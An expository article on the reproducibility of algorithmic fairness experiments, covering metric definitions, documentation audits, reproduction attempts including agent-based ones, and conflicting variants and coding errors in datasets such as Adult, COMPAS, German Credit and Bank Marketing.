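# Reproducibility of algorithmic fairness experiments and the role of shared data-loading code

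## What a fairness experiment measures and what it means to reproduce one

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Much of its evidence comes from experiments with classifiers, programs that learn from past records to assign each new case to a class, such as "will repay the loan" or "will not". A typical paper trains a classifier on a public table of personal records, then reports how unequally it treats men and women, or groups defined by race or age, and how far a new method narrows the gap. An experiment is reproducible if other people can get the same result. For fairness experiments, that depends on many small decisions made in getting from the table to the published number.

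### From a raw file to a number

Adult is the tabular dataset that fairness researchers have used most often. Each row describes one person who answered the US Current Population Survey in March 1994, with columns such as age, education, occupation, sex and race.

The researcher first picks a target, the column the classifier has to predict. In Adult the target is, by convention, whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness datasets*, call this threshold arbitrary and high, and note that both accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to it. For ACSIncome, a newer census table built for the same kind of prediction, the benchmark *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses the median, about $38,000, as the threshold.

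The researcher next chooses the features, which are the columns the classifier may use, and the protected attribute, which is the characteristic used to compare how people are treated. Defining the protected attribute may take more than naming a column, because many methods accept only two groups and a column with more values must be binarised, or reduced to two. In a German loan dataset, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) separates people aged 25 to 60 from everyone younger or older. A single cut at 25 would be equally defensible. Both choices would produce a results row labelled "age", but the rows would compare different groups of people.

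The researcher then prepares the data. About 7% of Adult's rows lack at least one value, so they either drop those rows or fill in each missing value with a guess, such as the column's most common value. They must also convert words to numbers, usually by making one yes-or-no column per category, and they may merge small groups into a larger "other". Then they randomly split the rows into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they score it. The seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines which rows go into each set.

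Training begins only after these steps. The first model serves as the baseline and normally has no fairness method attached. It might be a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The researcher then adds a fairness intervention, a method meant to reduce the differences between groups, and scores the result on the same test rows.

Researchers sort interventions by the moment at which they act:

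- **Before training (pre-processing).** The method changes the data. Reweighing, for example, gives some rows more weight than others, so that in the weighted table the outcome no longer depends on the group.
- **During training (in-processing).** The method changes how the model learns. In adversarial debiasing a second model tries to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output, and the classifier pays a penalty when the guess succeeds.
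- **After training (post-processing).** The method leaves the model alone and changes its predictions, for example by setting a separate cut-off score for each group.

The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covered 341 publications and found 212 in-processing methods, 123 pre-processing methods and 56 post-processing methods.

Most fairness papers conclude by reporting how much a method narrowed a fairness gap and how much accuracy fell. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It studies large models that are pretrained on many tables and then predict on a new one without further training. Its intervention is applied during pretraining, on synthetic data, before the model is given any real dataset. The experiments cover 120 tasks that combine five prediction problems from US census data with three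 protected attributes and eight states, plus 12 tasks from six older benchmarks. The paper reports fairness gains of 32–75% over the strongest existing model of this type, with a 2–11% loss in accuracy.

### Two metrics from one table of counts

"The gap" needs a definition. Suppose that a classifier has predicted high income for a test set of 700 people, with these invented counts:

| | Men | Women |
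|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 500 | 200 |
| Truly high income | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, predicted high | 70 | 15 |
| Truly low income | 400 | 180 |
| Of these, predicted high | 80 | 9 |

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive prediction (here, high income), $Y$ for the true outcome and $A$ for the group. The demographic parity difference is the largest gap between groups in the share of people who receive the positive prediction:

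$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

The classifier predicts high income for 150 of the 500 men (0.30) and for 24 of the 200 women (0.12), so the difference is 0.18.

Demographic parity takes no account of who really has a high income. In this table 20% of the men do and 10% of the women, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would score 0.10. Equalized odds instead compares people whose true outcome is the same. It uses the true-positive rate, the share of truly positive people whom the classifier marks positive, and the false-positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom it wrongly marks positive. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, which *FairFML* (2024), a paper on predicting cardiac arrest outcomes, writes as one formula:

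$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y} \left( \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) \right)$$

The true-positive rates are 70/100 = 0.70 for men and 15/20 = 0.75 for women, a gap of 0.05. The false-positive rates are 80/400 = 0.20 and 9/180 = 0.05, a gap of 0.15. The equalized odds difference is therefore 0.15. For both metrics, 0 means no measured difference.

Papers do not use these names uniformly. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with a Python package for loading them. The paper's printed formula for "Equalized Odds Difference" compares only true-positive rates, so it gives 0.05 instead of 0.15 on the counts above. Most of the literature calls that quantity the equal opportunity difference. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains that equal opportunity is the weaker criterion, because a classifier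 with equalized odds always satisfies it but a classifier that satisfies it may not have equalized odds. *Reranking individuals* (2024) uses the abbreviation EOD for equal opportunity difference.

Other variants combine the two gaps differently. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) adds them, which gives 0.20. Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, takes the larger gap by default but can return the mean instead, here 0.10. AIF360, another toolkit, also offers an "average odds difference", which averages the gaps with their signs. Women in the example have a slightly higher true-positive rate and a lower false-positive rate, so the gaps partly cancel and the result is −0.05. The same classifier and test set have now produced five values, with names that a hurried reader could confuse. A second team could repeat every earlier step perfectly, pick the wrong definition, and conclude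 that the original result was false.

Even with the formula settled, fairness metrics are more fragile than accuracy. Accuracy is a single rate over all 700 people. A fairness metric is a difference between two rates, so it is affected by the chance error in each, and one of the rates often rests on a small group. In the example, the true-positive rate for women rests on 20 people. If just one of the 15 women whom the classifier got right falls on the other side of the cut-off, accuracy falls from 82.3% to 82.1%, while the true-positive gap falls from 0.05 to zero. The worked example in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* has 18 people in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. That score comes from three people: the two truly negative members of one group, who both received a positive prediction, and the only truly negative member of another, who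 did not. According to the same guide, it is hard to tell a trend from chance in very small groups, and an imbalance between positive and negative cases makes this harder. A claim about an intervention is even more fragile, because it rests on the difference between the gap with the method and the gap without it, and so depends on four rates.

### The three datasets behind most results

Group sizes depend on the dataset, and for years the field relied on very few datasets. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles from seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35, Communities and Crime in 26, and Bank Marketing in 19. The survey documents more than 200 datasets, over 100 of which appeared in only one article.

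Each row of COMPAS describes a defendant in Broward County, Florida, who was scored in 2013 or 2014 with a commercial risk-assessment tool of the same name. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data to audit the tool for racial bias. The usual target is whether the person reoffended within two years, but as Fabris and colleagues stress, the column records a new arrest, which also depends on where and whom the police patrol. "Positive" normally means the bad outcome in COMPAS, whereas in Adult it means the good one. Swapping the labels doesn't change the equalized odds difference, because it only exchanges the two gaps and the metric takes the larger. A metric based only on true positive rates would change, from 0.05 to 0.15 in the income example.

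German Credit is much smaller, with 1,000 rows. Each row describes a person who received a loan from a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the target is whether that person paid every instalment on time. If a researcher holds back 30% of the rows for testing, the test set will contain about 60 people from an age group that makes up a fifth of the data. The true-positive rate for that group is computed from only some of those 60, either the good payers or the bad payers, depending on which class is treated as positive.

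Researchers have kept using the same datasets since the survey. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that the same three were the most used in the software engineering literature, with 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS. *Where to Intervene?*, from July 2026, still includes Adult and COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues attribute this dominance to influential early papers, which made the datasets famous and gave later researchers good reason to test new methods on the same data.

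Results from papers that use the same dataset should be easy to compare if the papers also use the same file and prepare it the same way, but a shared dataset name doesn't guarantee either. For COMPAS, Fabris and colleagues note that the only standard preparation procedure is ProPublica's, which they consider insufficient. They expect this to make results harder to reproduce and methods harder to compare.

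### Rerunning, rebuilding and retesting

Papers define "reproducible" and "replicable" in conflicting ways, so plainer verbs are safer for describing what counts as reproducing a fairness result. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS conference programme, calls work reproducible when the same analysis is repeated on the same data, and replicable when the data are different. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), replicability means that another team writes its own code, possibly uses other data, and gets qualitatively similar results. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects many such definitions, including one by Drummond that reverses the terms: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

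Rerunning an experiment means running the original code on the original data, which requires the scripts, the exact data file, the software versions and the seeds. Kenfack and colleagues provide trained models and scripts for their main results. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the published number, but not that the number is right, because a script that confuses two category codes will confuse them on every run. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that the same code on the same data is more likely to give the same result, including any errors caused by the code or the data.

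Rebuilding an experiment means constructing it again from its description. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* states that observations count as the same only if the pre-processing was exactly the same, so the description must include every step from the raw file onwards. "We used Adult with sex as the protected attribute" leaves open the treatment of missing values, the choice of columns, the encoding, the split and the formula for the metric. With only two options for each of these, the sentence fits 32 different experiments. If the second team's result then differs from the first, nobody can tell whether the original was wrong or the second team made different choices.

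Retesting checks whether the conclusion holds on other data, or on the same data under other reasonable choices. The numbers are expected to differ, but the method should still narrow the gap or beat its rivals. A result can fail this test even if rerunning the original experiment reproduces it exactly. Retesting matters most to people who want to apply a method to their own records.

A loading package is shared software that downloads a dataset and returns it in a form ready for an experiment. It mainly helps with rebuilding. If a paper names the package, its version, the dataset's identifier and every setting that departs from the default, a second team can run the data steps as code instead of interpreting a written description. FairGround's package covers loading, preparation and splitting, so the paper must still specify the training procedure, the intervention's settings and the metric's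 definition. A package adds little to a rerun if the original scripts and exact data file are already available. For retesting, it makes further datasets easy to try, but the results can mislead. If every paper accepts the same defaults, their agreement does not show whether the findings hold under others. Simson and colleagues describe their defaults as transparent baselines that users can change, and do not claim that they are correct everywhere.

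## How much published fairness work can be reconstructed

To rebuild a fairness experiment from its description, another team needs to know at least which column the classifier predicted, which columns it learned from, and how the original researchers defined the protected attribute. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) checked how often published papers give this information.

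### What papers report about their data

The audit builds on the survey by Fabris and colleagues but covers only classification on tabular data. This left 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021, which use 36 datasets. Most of the papers use several datasets, so the auditors graded each paper's use of each dataset separately, for a total of 280 uses.

Simson and two research assistants divided the datasets among themselves at random. For each use, they read the paper and its supplement, then looked for code by searching the text for "github" and "gitlab", checking the publisher's page for attached files, and searching the web for the paper's title. They then graded the information on the target, the features and the protected attribute. "Yes" meant that a reader could reconstruct the choice, "guessable" meant that someone who knew the dataset could make an educated guess, and "no"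 meant that the information was insufficient or absent. Eighteen uses did not involve an ordinary prediction task, which left 262 to grade.

| What was missing | Dataset uses affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 41 of 262 | 16% |
| Protected attribute | 23 of 262 | 9% |
| Features (not enough information) | 98 of 262 | 37% |
| Features (only guessable) | 34 of 262 | 13% |
| Code for the paper's analyses | 172 of 280 | 61% |

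The protected attribute is the best documented choice, and the features are the worst documented. In half of the experiments (132), a second team would have to guess which features the classifier used, or would have no basis for a guess. Simson and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that a dataset's name is enough to identify how it was used. But papers that do document their choices use the same dataset in different ways, and in the audit's case study of Bank Marketing, those differences changed which model looked fairest. Simson's doctoral thesis, *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (2026), presents the FairGround corpus and its loading package as a response to some of these practices.

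The three grades cover only part of what someone needs to rebuild an experiment. A paper could be graded "yes" on all three and still not mention its missing values, its train-test split or its seed, so the share of experiments that can be rebuilt exactly is probably smaller than the table implies. The grades also involve some judgement, particularly between "guessable" and "no", and the first author checked only a subset of them.

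The audit found matching code for 108 of the 280 dataset uses, or 39%. It describes this as a share of publications, but a paper with five datasets counts five times. The auditors also rejected any repository that contained the new method without the experiments. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of 341 publications, found that 192 of them, or 56%, shared source code. The survey counts each publication once and records only whether source code was available, which may explain part of the difference. The yearly share did not rise steadily over the survey's earlier years. It ranged from 17% to 67% between 2009 and 2016, and was 46% in 2018 and 49% in 2019.

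The audit's corpus ends in June 2021, so the audit also includes a check of papers from two 2023 conferences, FAccT and ICML, with "fair" in the title. Adult was still the most used dataset, with 13 uses, ahead of Folktables, a newer family of census datasets, with 10 and COMPAS with 8. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same as before. The check recorded only which datasets and protected attributes researchers used, without regrading the documentation or searching for code, so it doesn't show whether reporting had improved.

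Releasing code is now common in machine learning generally. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check which NeurIPS 2025 papers came with code, data and trained models. Of the 687 papers it fully verified, 33% came with all three, and another 44% with code and data but no trained models. Only 13% were experimental papers with public data and no code. These figures are not directly comparable with the 39%, because the criteria differ and few of the papers are likely to be about fairness.

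Recent fairness papers still vary in how much they release. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) comes with the configuration and workflow that generate its figures and tables. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026) includes the experimental protocol and complete result tables, but no public code. Both papers fill in the NeurIPS checklist, under which reviewers may not reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution.

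### What happened when people tried

An audit of documentation can only estimate how hard a reconstruction would be. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), Boratto, Fenu and colleagues attempted reconstructions in a neighbouring field, systems that recommend films or music. They collected 15 papers that proposed ways to treat groups of users more equally, looked for the code, and e-mailed the authors as a last resort. They called a paper reproducible if they obtained working code that needed only minimal changes to accept another dataset and return its recommendations. Eight of the 15 papers (53%) met this standard. For some of the others, the code they obtained lacked many parts of the method.

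Boratto and colleagues reproduced eight of 15 papers, but only two of the eight linked to code that worked as it stood. One team had shared its code at a tutorial, and the other five papers became reproducible only after Boratto and colleagues e-mailed the authors. Two of those five had published incomplete code. One repository held only the final re-ranking step, and the other omitted important components.

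Boratto and colleagues prepared two datasets themselves, made their own splits and ran all eight methods under one protocol, so a method could pass without matching its published numbers. Only a few methods substantially reduced unfairness, and they rarely did so under both of the team's fairness definitions. The original papers may well have been correct on their own data, but two of the eight did not specify their train-test split, so even a team with the code would have had trouble checking.

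### One paper, three verdicts

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi et al., 2021) is one of the few fairness papers on tabular data that several teams have tried to reproduce. It describes how an attacker could make a classifier less fair by adding altered rows to its training data. In the "anchoring attack", the attacker adds slightly changed copies of existing rows with their outcomes flipped, which shifts the classifier's decisions against one group. In the "influence attack", the attacker repeatedly adjusts the added rows in whichever direction worsens the trained model's score on a measure that includes unfairness.

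Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues, in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tried to reproduce the original paper for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2021, an organised effort to rerun published work. They could not reproduce the results from the paper alone, and found it difficult even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they obtained similar findings for three of the five main claims. Changing the rule for when an attack stops also changed how effective the attacks were, so a detail that a paper might easily omit could affect its main result.

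Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), in a report also titled *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, were more positive. They confirmed most of the original claims, including that both attacks reduce fairness more than earlier attacks do, and supplied errata and explanations for the rest. They also listed the missing details needed to repeat the work. Yet Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of ’Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks’*, published their report under the label that the journal ReScience C uses for an unsuccessful replication.

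When a paper's description of its experiment has gaps, each team trying to reproduce it has to fill them, so the team is partly testing its own guesses. Three competent teams can fill the same gaps differently and honestly disagree about whether the paper holds up, so it would be a mistake to decide by majority vote.

Reproductions of fairness methods for graphs (networks of linked people or items) have gone somewhat better. *Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) tested a method for graphs with missing attributes. The trends matched the original and supported its claims, but the numbers for every method differed slightly, possibly because the optimisation is not deterministic. The team got the original seeds only by asking the authors. *Reassessing Fairness* confirmed that NIFA, an attack on graph models, makes predictions less fair. It only partly supported the claim that NIFA outperforms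 existing attacks, because of limitations with the baselines. Claims that one method outperforms others are generally harder to reproduce, since a second team also needs working versions of the other methods.

### Automated attempts in 2026

AI agents can now attempt reproductions in large numbers. The large studies of 2026 cover machine learning as a whole, not fairness in particular, but they help readers judge what a failed attempt means.

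The biggest of these reproduction efforts was a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, about 12%, as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, much as they had with the fairness attacks.

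In a more controlled test, Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and selected one result from each in advance. They gave four AI agents the paper, whatever its authors had released, and a computing budget. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and trained models were all available, and 27% when it had to train the model itself. Without code, the best rate was 15%. So missing code does make a large difference, although the three groups contain different papers, which may also differ in difficulty.

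Even the 41% is hard to blame on the papers, because the researchers had verified that everything necessary was available. The agents caused many of the failures. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget, and the most common error was writing a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents ran on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a stronger system might well do better on the same papers.

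Agents can also look for reproducibility problems without running code. In *ReproRepo* (2026), agents read papers and their code and predicted what would block a reproduction. For most papers, they identified problems that human users had reported, but they struggled to pinpoint where in the code the problems were.

### Unreported and incorrect are different faults

The documentation audit measures only whether results are unreported, meaning that too little has been published for someone else to reconstruct them. It doesn't test whether the numbers, or the claims based on them, are correct. The 98 experiments with unusable descriptions of their features may all have been carried out perfectly. Nobody outside the original teams can tell, which is a serious problem but not evidence of error.

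In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. The papers' authors had first filled in a checklist of what their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. The initial check was unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results, but the agent judged that 68 of these required nothing from the authors. Private data or a very long computation, for example, can block a rerun without anyone having made a mistake. Three of the 48 results that passed the check still needed clarification or repair.

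People who check a paper can also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a case from the ICML event in which a reproduction had compared running times in different units, so the organisers withdrew the finding that the original paper was wrong.

With German Credit, by contrast, good documentation exposed an error. Of the 22 papers in the fairness audit that used this dataset, 10 reported extracting each person's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. A paper that described this step in full could have earned a "yes" for its protected attribute, but its comparison of men and women would still have been invalid. Simson and colleagues point out that readers could spot the mistake only because the papers described this step. The same mistake could go unnoticed in a paper that reported less.

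The two faults also need different remedies. Authors can often supply an unreported step in a paragraph or a script, even years later, as the replies to Boratto's e-mails show. If a step is incorrect, someone has to redo the analysis, and the conclusion may no longer hold.

### Where the released code begins

Released code records what researchers did more exactly than prose can, but only for the steps it includes. Dong and colleagues warn that a script may recreate a table by reading results saved earlier, without running the experiment that produced them. The table will then match the paper even if rerunning the experiment would give different results.

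The same problem arises earlier when a release begins with a processed data file. Somebody has already dropped rows, merged groups and encoded categories. If the scripts for those steps are missing, a second team can repeat the training and get the published number without learning who is in the data. In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) reproduced their earlier work on fairness in recommender systems and described the code, settings and computing environment in detail, but the datasets they document are preprocessed. Simson and colleagues therefore recommend that authors release all their preparation code even when they also supply the processed data.

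The public repository for one of the fairness-attack reproductions, imandrealombardo's *Reproducibility of Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, offers three places to start. A notebook evaluates pre-trained models, a script retrains them from processed files, and separate scripts create those files from the downloaded datasets. According to the instructions, the separate scripts don't need to be run because the processed files are already provided. Running only the notebook checks the evaluation, while retraining the models from the processed files still leaves the data preparation unchecked.

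Even rerunning the code from the beginning would not catch every error. One of the three datasets in the repository is German Credit, which does not reliably record sex, but the preparation code labels each borrower as male or female. Anyone who reruns it will get the same labels as the team did.

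## Different datasets published under the same name

One dataset name often covers several files, and even complete code gives a different result if a second team runs it on a different file. Simson and colleagues ran into this problem when they assembled the FairGround corpus, so they gave every dataset variant a separate entry. Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit account for 11 of the corpus's 44 entries.

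The table lists the main variants of those three datasets and of Adult. The column counts include the target.

| Name | Variant | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Older file (`bank-full.csv`) | 45,211 | 17 |
| | 10% sample of the older file (`bank.csv`) | 4,521 | 17 |
| | Newer file (`bank-additional-full.csv`) | 41,188 | 21 |
| | 10% sample of the newer file (`bank-additional.csv`) | 4,119 | 21 |
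| COMPAS | Raw scores | 60,843 | 28 |
| | All pretrial defendants | 11,757 | 47 |
| | Two-year reoffending | 7,214 | 53 |
| | Two-year reoffending, ProPublica's regression sample | 6,172 | 53 |
| | Two-year reoffending, corrected cut-off date | 6,216 | 53 |
| | Two-year violent reoffending | 4,743 | 54 |
| Adult | Training file | 32,561 | 15 |
| | Training file, complete rows only | 30,162 | 15 |
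| | Training and test files | 48,842 | 15 |
| | Training and test files, complete rows only | 45,222 | 15 |
| German Credit | Original | 1,000 | 21 |
| | Numeric | 1,000 | 25 |
| | One-hot (one yes/no column per category) | 1,000 | 65 |
| | South German Credit (corrected) | 1,000 | 21 |

### What each name leaves open

Bank Marketing records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, and the target is whether the customer subscribed. Its official source, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) page, has an older file, a newer one with more columns, and a random 10% sample of each for slow algorithms. The newer file adds economic indicators such as the Euribor interest rate but lacks the customer's average bank balance, which the older one includes. Both files have an education column, but it has three levels in the older file and seven in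 the newer one, not counting "unknown".

The official page makes the files harder to tell apart. Its table of variables combines the older file's balance column with the newer file's education categories, and its summary lists 17 inputs for the older file, which has 16 inputs and a target. In their audit, Simson and colleagues found two of the four files in use.

Copies on other sites make the name even less informative. R Documentation's *bank* describes a processed copy of the newer file for users of the statistical language R. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the user mstz uploaded the older file as *bank*. That upload is tagged as having between 1,000 and 10,000 rows, but the file has 45,211.

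COMPAS has more variants because ProPublica cut the data down in stages. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office supplied scores for 18,610 people, of whom 11,757 received theirs before trial. ProPublica then removed people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214. For its regressions, it also needed details of the criminal case behind each score, which reduced the sample to 6,172. FairGround's two-year variant has 6,172 rows, so it matches the regression sample, not the larger file ProPublica published.

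A separate file covers violent reoffending and has a different target and different rows. In ProPublica's regression samples, 46% of people reoffended within two years (2,809 of 6,172), but only 16% counted as violent reoffenders (652 of 4,020). A classifier's scores on the two files are therefore not comparable, even if papers call both files COMPAS.

Fairness Measures' *Datasets and Software for Detecting Algorithmic Discrimination*, a catalogue for researchers, lists COMPAS with 60,843 rows and 28 columns, the dimensions of the raw-scores file. That file has several rows per person because each defendant received separate scores for reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. Splitting the rows at random would put many of the same people in both the training and test sets.

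Unofficial copies of COMPAS are harder to assess. Simson and colleagues left three of them out of FairGround because they could not establish how these differed from ProPublica's release. One came from the data-sharing site Kaggle, and the other two each appeared in a single paper. OpenML's *compas-two-years* (2019) has 14 columns, and its uploader reduced the data to "relevant features" without explaining the choice. The Hugging Face upload *Compas*, which has only a one-sentence description, pairs a configuration named after two-year reoffending with the file on violent reoffending.

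Adult has fewer sources of confusion, but they affect a large share of the rows. Its donors split it into a training file of 32,561 rows and a test file of 16,281. Some researchers use only the training file and split it again, while others combine the two files and make a new split. Dropping every row with a missing value produces two more versions. If researchers hold back 30% for testing, they score the classifier on about 9,800 people with the training file alone and about 14,700 with both files. This difference matters most for metrics computed on small groups.

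Every version of German Credit covers the same 1,000 borrowers, but the columns differ. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) offers the original file, in which codes such as "A92" stand for categories, and a numeric version from Strathclyde University, which turned some ordered categories into integers and added indicator columns for algorithms that cannot handle categories. FairGround also includes a one-hot version in which age is already split at 25, so researchers testing another age boundary may need a different file.

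Two R packages each have a dataset called `GermanCredit`. RDocumentation's *Statlog German Credit* lists 21 variables, while the copy in RDocumentation's *German Credit Data* splits many predictors into yes/no columns. OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* omits several columns that the uploader judged unimportant or badly described.

### Why German Credit does not identify women

Researchers who compare men and women in German Credit normally use its ninth column, "Personal status and sex". The original UCI page still gives these meanings for the codes:

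| Code | Meaning on the original page |
|---|---|
| A91 | Male, divorced or separated |
| A92 | Female, divorced, separated or married |
| A93 | Male, single |
| A94 | Male, married or widowed |
| A95 | Female, single |

This list appears to encode sex, so a researcher labels borrowers coded A92 or A95 as women and everyone else as men. But A95 never occurs in the data, which might have prompted suspicion. If the list were right, the bank's 1,000 borrowers would include no single women.

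The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the problem in a 2019 report, *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*, using another release of the same data and other German-language sources. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts the corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019). In the corrected code table, code 2, which corresponds to A92, covers both non-single women and single men, so nobody can tell the two groups apart. The table also does not list widowed women in any of the female categories.

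The usual recoding therefore labels an unknown number of single men as women. It also labels single women as men, because code 4 means single women in the corrected table but married or widowed men in the old list.

The wrong list does little harm when the column is used only for prediction, because a model that treats the codes as arbitrary categories learns the same pattern whatever the labels are. The error matters when a researcher uses the column as a protected attribute, because a fairness metric then compares two mixtures of sex and marital status. Even if the gap between them is real and a method narrows it, neither result is evidence about men and women. The error affects the 10 of 22 audited papers that reported extracting sex from the data.

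### How a cut-off date inflated reoffending in COMPAS

The error in ProPublica's two-year file concerns which people it includes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the number of people in the file against their COMPAS screening date.

ProPublica had scores from January 2013 to December 2014 and criminal records up to 1 April 2016. To find out whether someone reoffended within two years, it needed two years of records after the screening. People screened after 1 April 2014 had less follow-up than that, so they should all have been left out. But the file includes everyone who either was observed for at least two years or committed a new offence within two years.

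Someone screened in September 2014 and arrested again in January 2015 stays in the file despite having less than two years of follow-up, because the new arrest meets the second condition. Someone screened at the same time but not arrested again is dropped. As a result, all 998 people in the file who were screened after 1 April 2014 are reoffenders.

Barenstein removed those 998 people and recalculated the results for the COMPAS scores, counting medium and high scores together as a prediction of reoffending:

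| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Did not reoffend within two years | 3,963 | 3,963 |
| Reoffending rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| False-positive rate | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| False-negative rate | 0.374 | 0.373 |
| Share of positive predictions that were right | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The false-positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score missed, stayed almost the same because 62% of the 998 extra reoffenders had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. The share of positive predictions that were right fell because the corrected data contain fewer reoffenders.

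ProPublica's best-known finding therefore holds in both files, with a false-positive rate of 0.448 for black defendants and 0.235 for white defendants. Among people with a medium or high score, however, the share who reoffended falls from 0.63 to 0.55 for black defendants and from 0.59 to 0.49 for white defendants. The racial gap in a fairness metric based on that share would grow from about four percentage points to about six.

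The correction did not change the false-positive rates of the existing COMPAS scores, but it could change those of newly trained classifiers. Most fairness papers use the file to train new classifiers, which learn from the extra reoffenders and may predict reoffending more often as a result.

Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had intended the rule or made a programming mistake. An even earlier cut-off might better account for time that people spent in jail, but Barenstein found that the results also held with an earlier cut-off. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had good reason to look for errors, but it used ProPublica's files in its published rebuttal and did not identify the problem.

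### What it takes to identify a variant

A source address distinguishes UCI's German Credit from the OpenML copy with missing columns. But one address can hold several files, as with Bank Marketing, and the owner can replace a file without changing its address. ProPublica's COMPAS repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*, has no numbered releases, but a researcher can still cite the file name and the Git commit hash, which identifies a saved state of the repository.

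Release dates help distinguish a file from later revisions, but they can be hard to interpret. UCI gives February 2012 as the donation date for Bank Marketing, but the description of the files cites a 2014 article, so someone must have revised at least the description later. UCI also gives the same date for all four files. Recording the download date gives later readers some idea of which revision the researcher received.

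A version number is more exact if the publisher raises it with every change and the reader knows what it refers to. OpenML's copy of German Credit is version 1, but that number refers to the OpenML upload, not to revisions of the original data. FairGround's archived releases preserve the code of the loading package, but the package downloads most data from the original sources, so a file could change while the package version stayed the same.

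Row and column counts are easy to report, distinguish most of the variants in the table, and can reveal accidental changes. *German Credit Risk*, the documentation for another R copy, gives 999 rows, one fewer than the original. The original file has no header row, and whoever prepared the copy had named the columns, so software may have mistaken the first borrower's record for a header. FairGround's count for Adult, 32,560, is also one row short of the training file.

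The original and corrected versions of German Credit both have 1,000 rows and 21 columns, so counts cannot distinguish them. Similar counts can also be misleading. The COMPAS regression sample has 6,172 rows and Barenstein's corrected file has 6,216, but ProPublica produced the smaller sample by removing people without suitable case information. That sample still has the inflated reoffending rate, at 45.5%.

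Of these identifiers, only a checksum would reliably reveal a single altered cell. A checksum is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, and changing one digit in one row produces a completely different string. Two teams that get the same SHA-256 checksum can safely assume they have the same file.

If someone saves the same table with different line endings or reorders its columns, the checksum changes even though every person's record is the same. A mismatch does not show what differs or which file is right. Researchers also need to state which file they computed the checksum from. UCI packs the Bank Marketing files into two zip archives, and an archive's checksum would not show which of the files inside it a paper had used.

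A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent reference that a publisher registers for an article or dataset. If the web address changes, the publisher updates the record so that the DOI still leads to the right page. A publisher can register one DOI for several files, so a DOI alone may not identify which file was used. UCI, for example, has one DOI for all four Bank Marketing files and another for both the original and numeric versions of German Credit.

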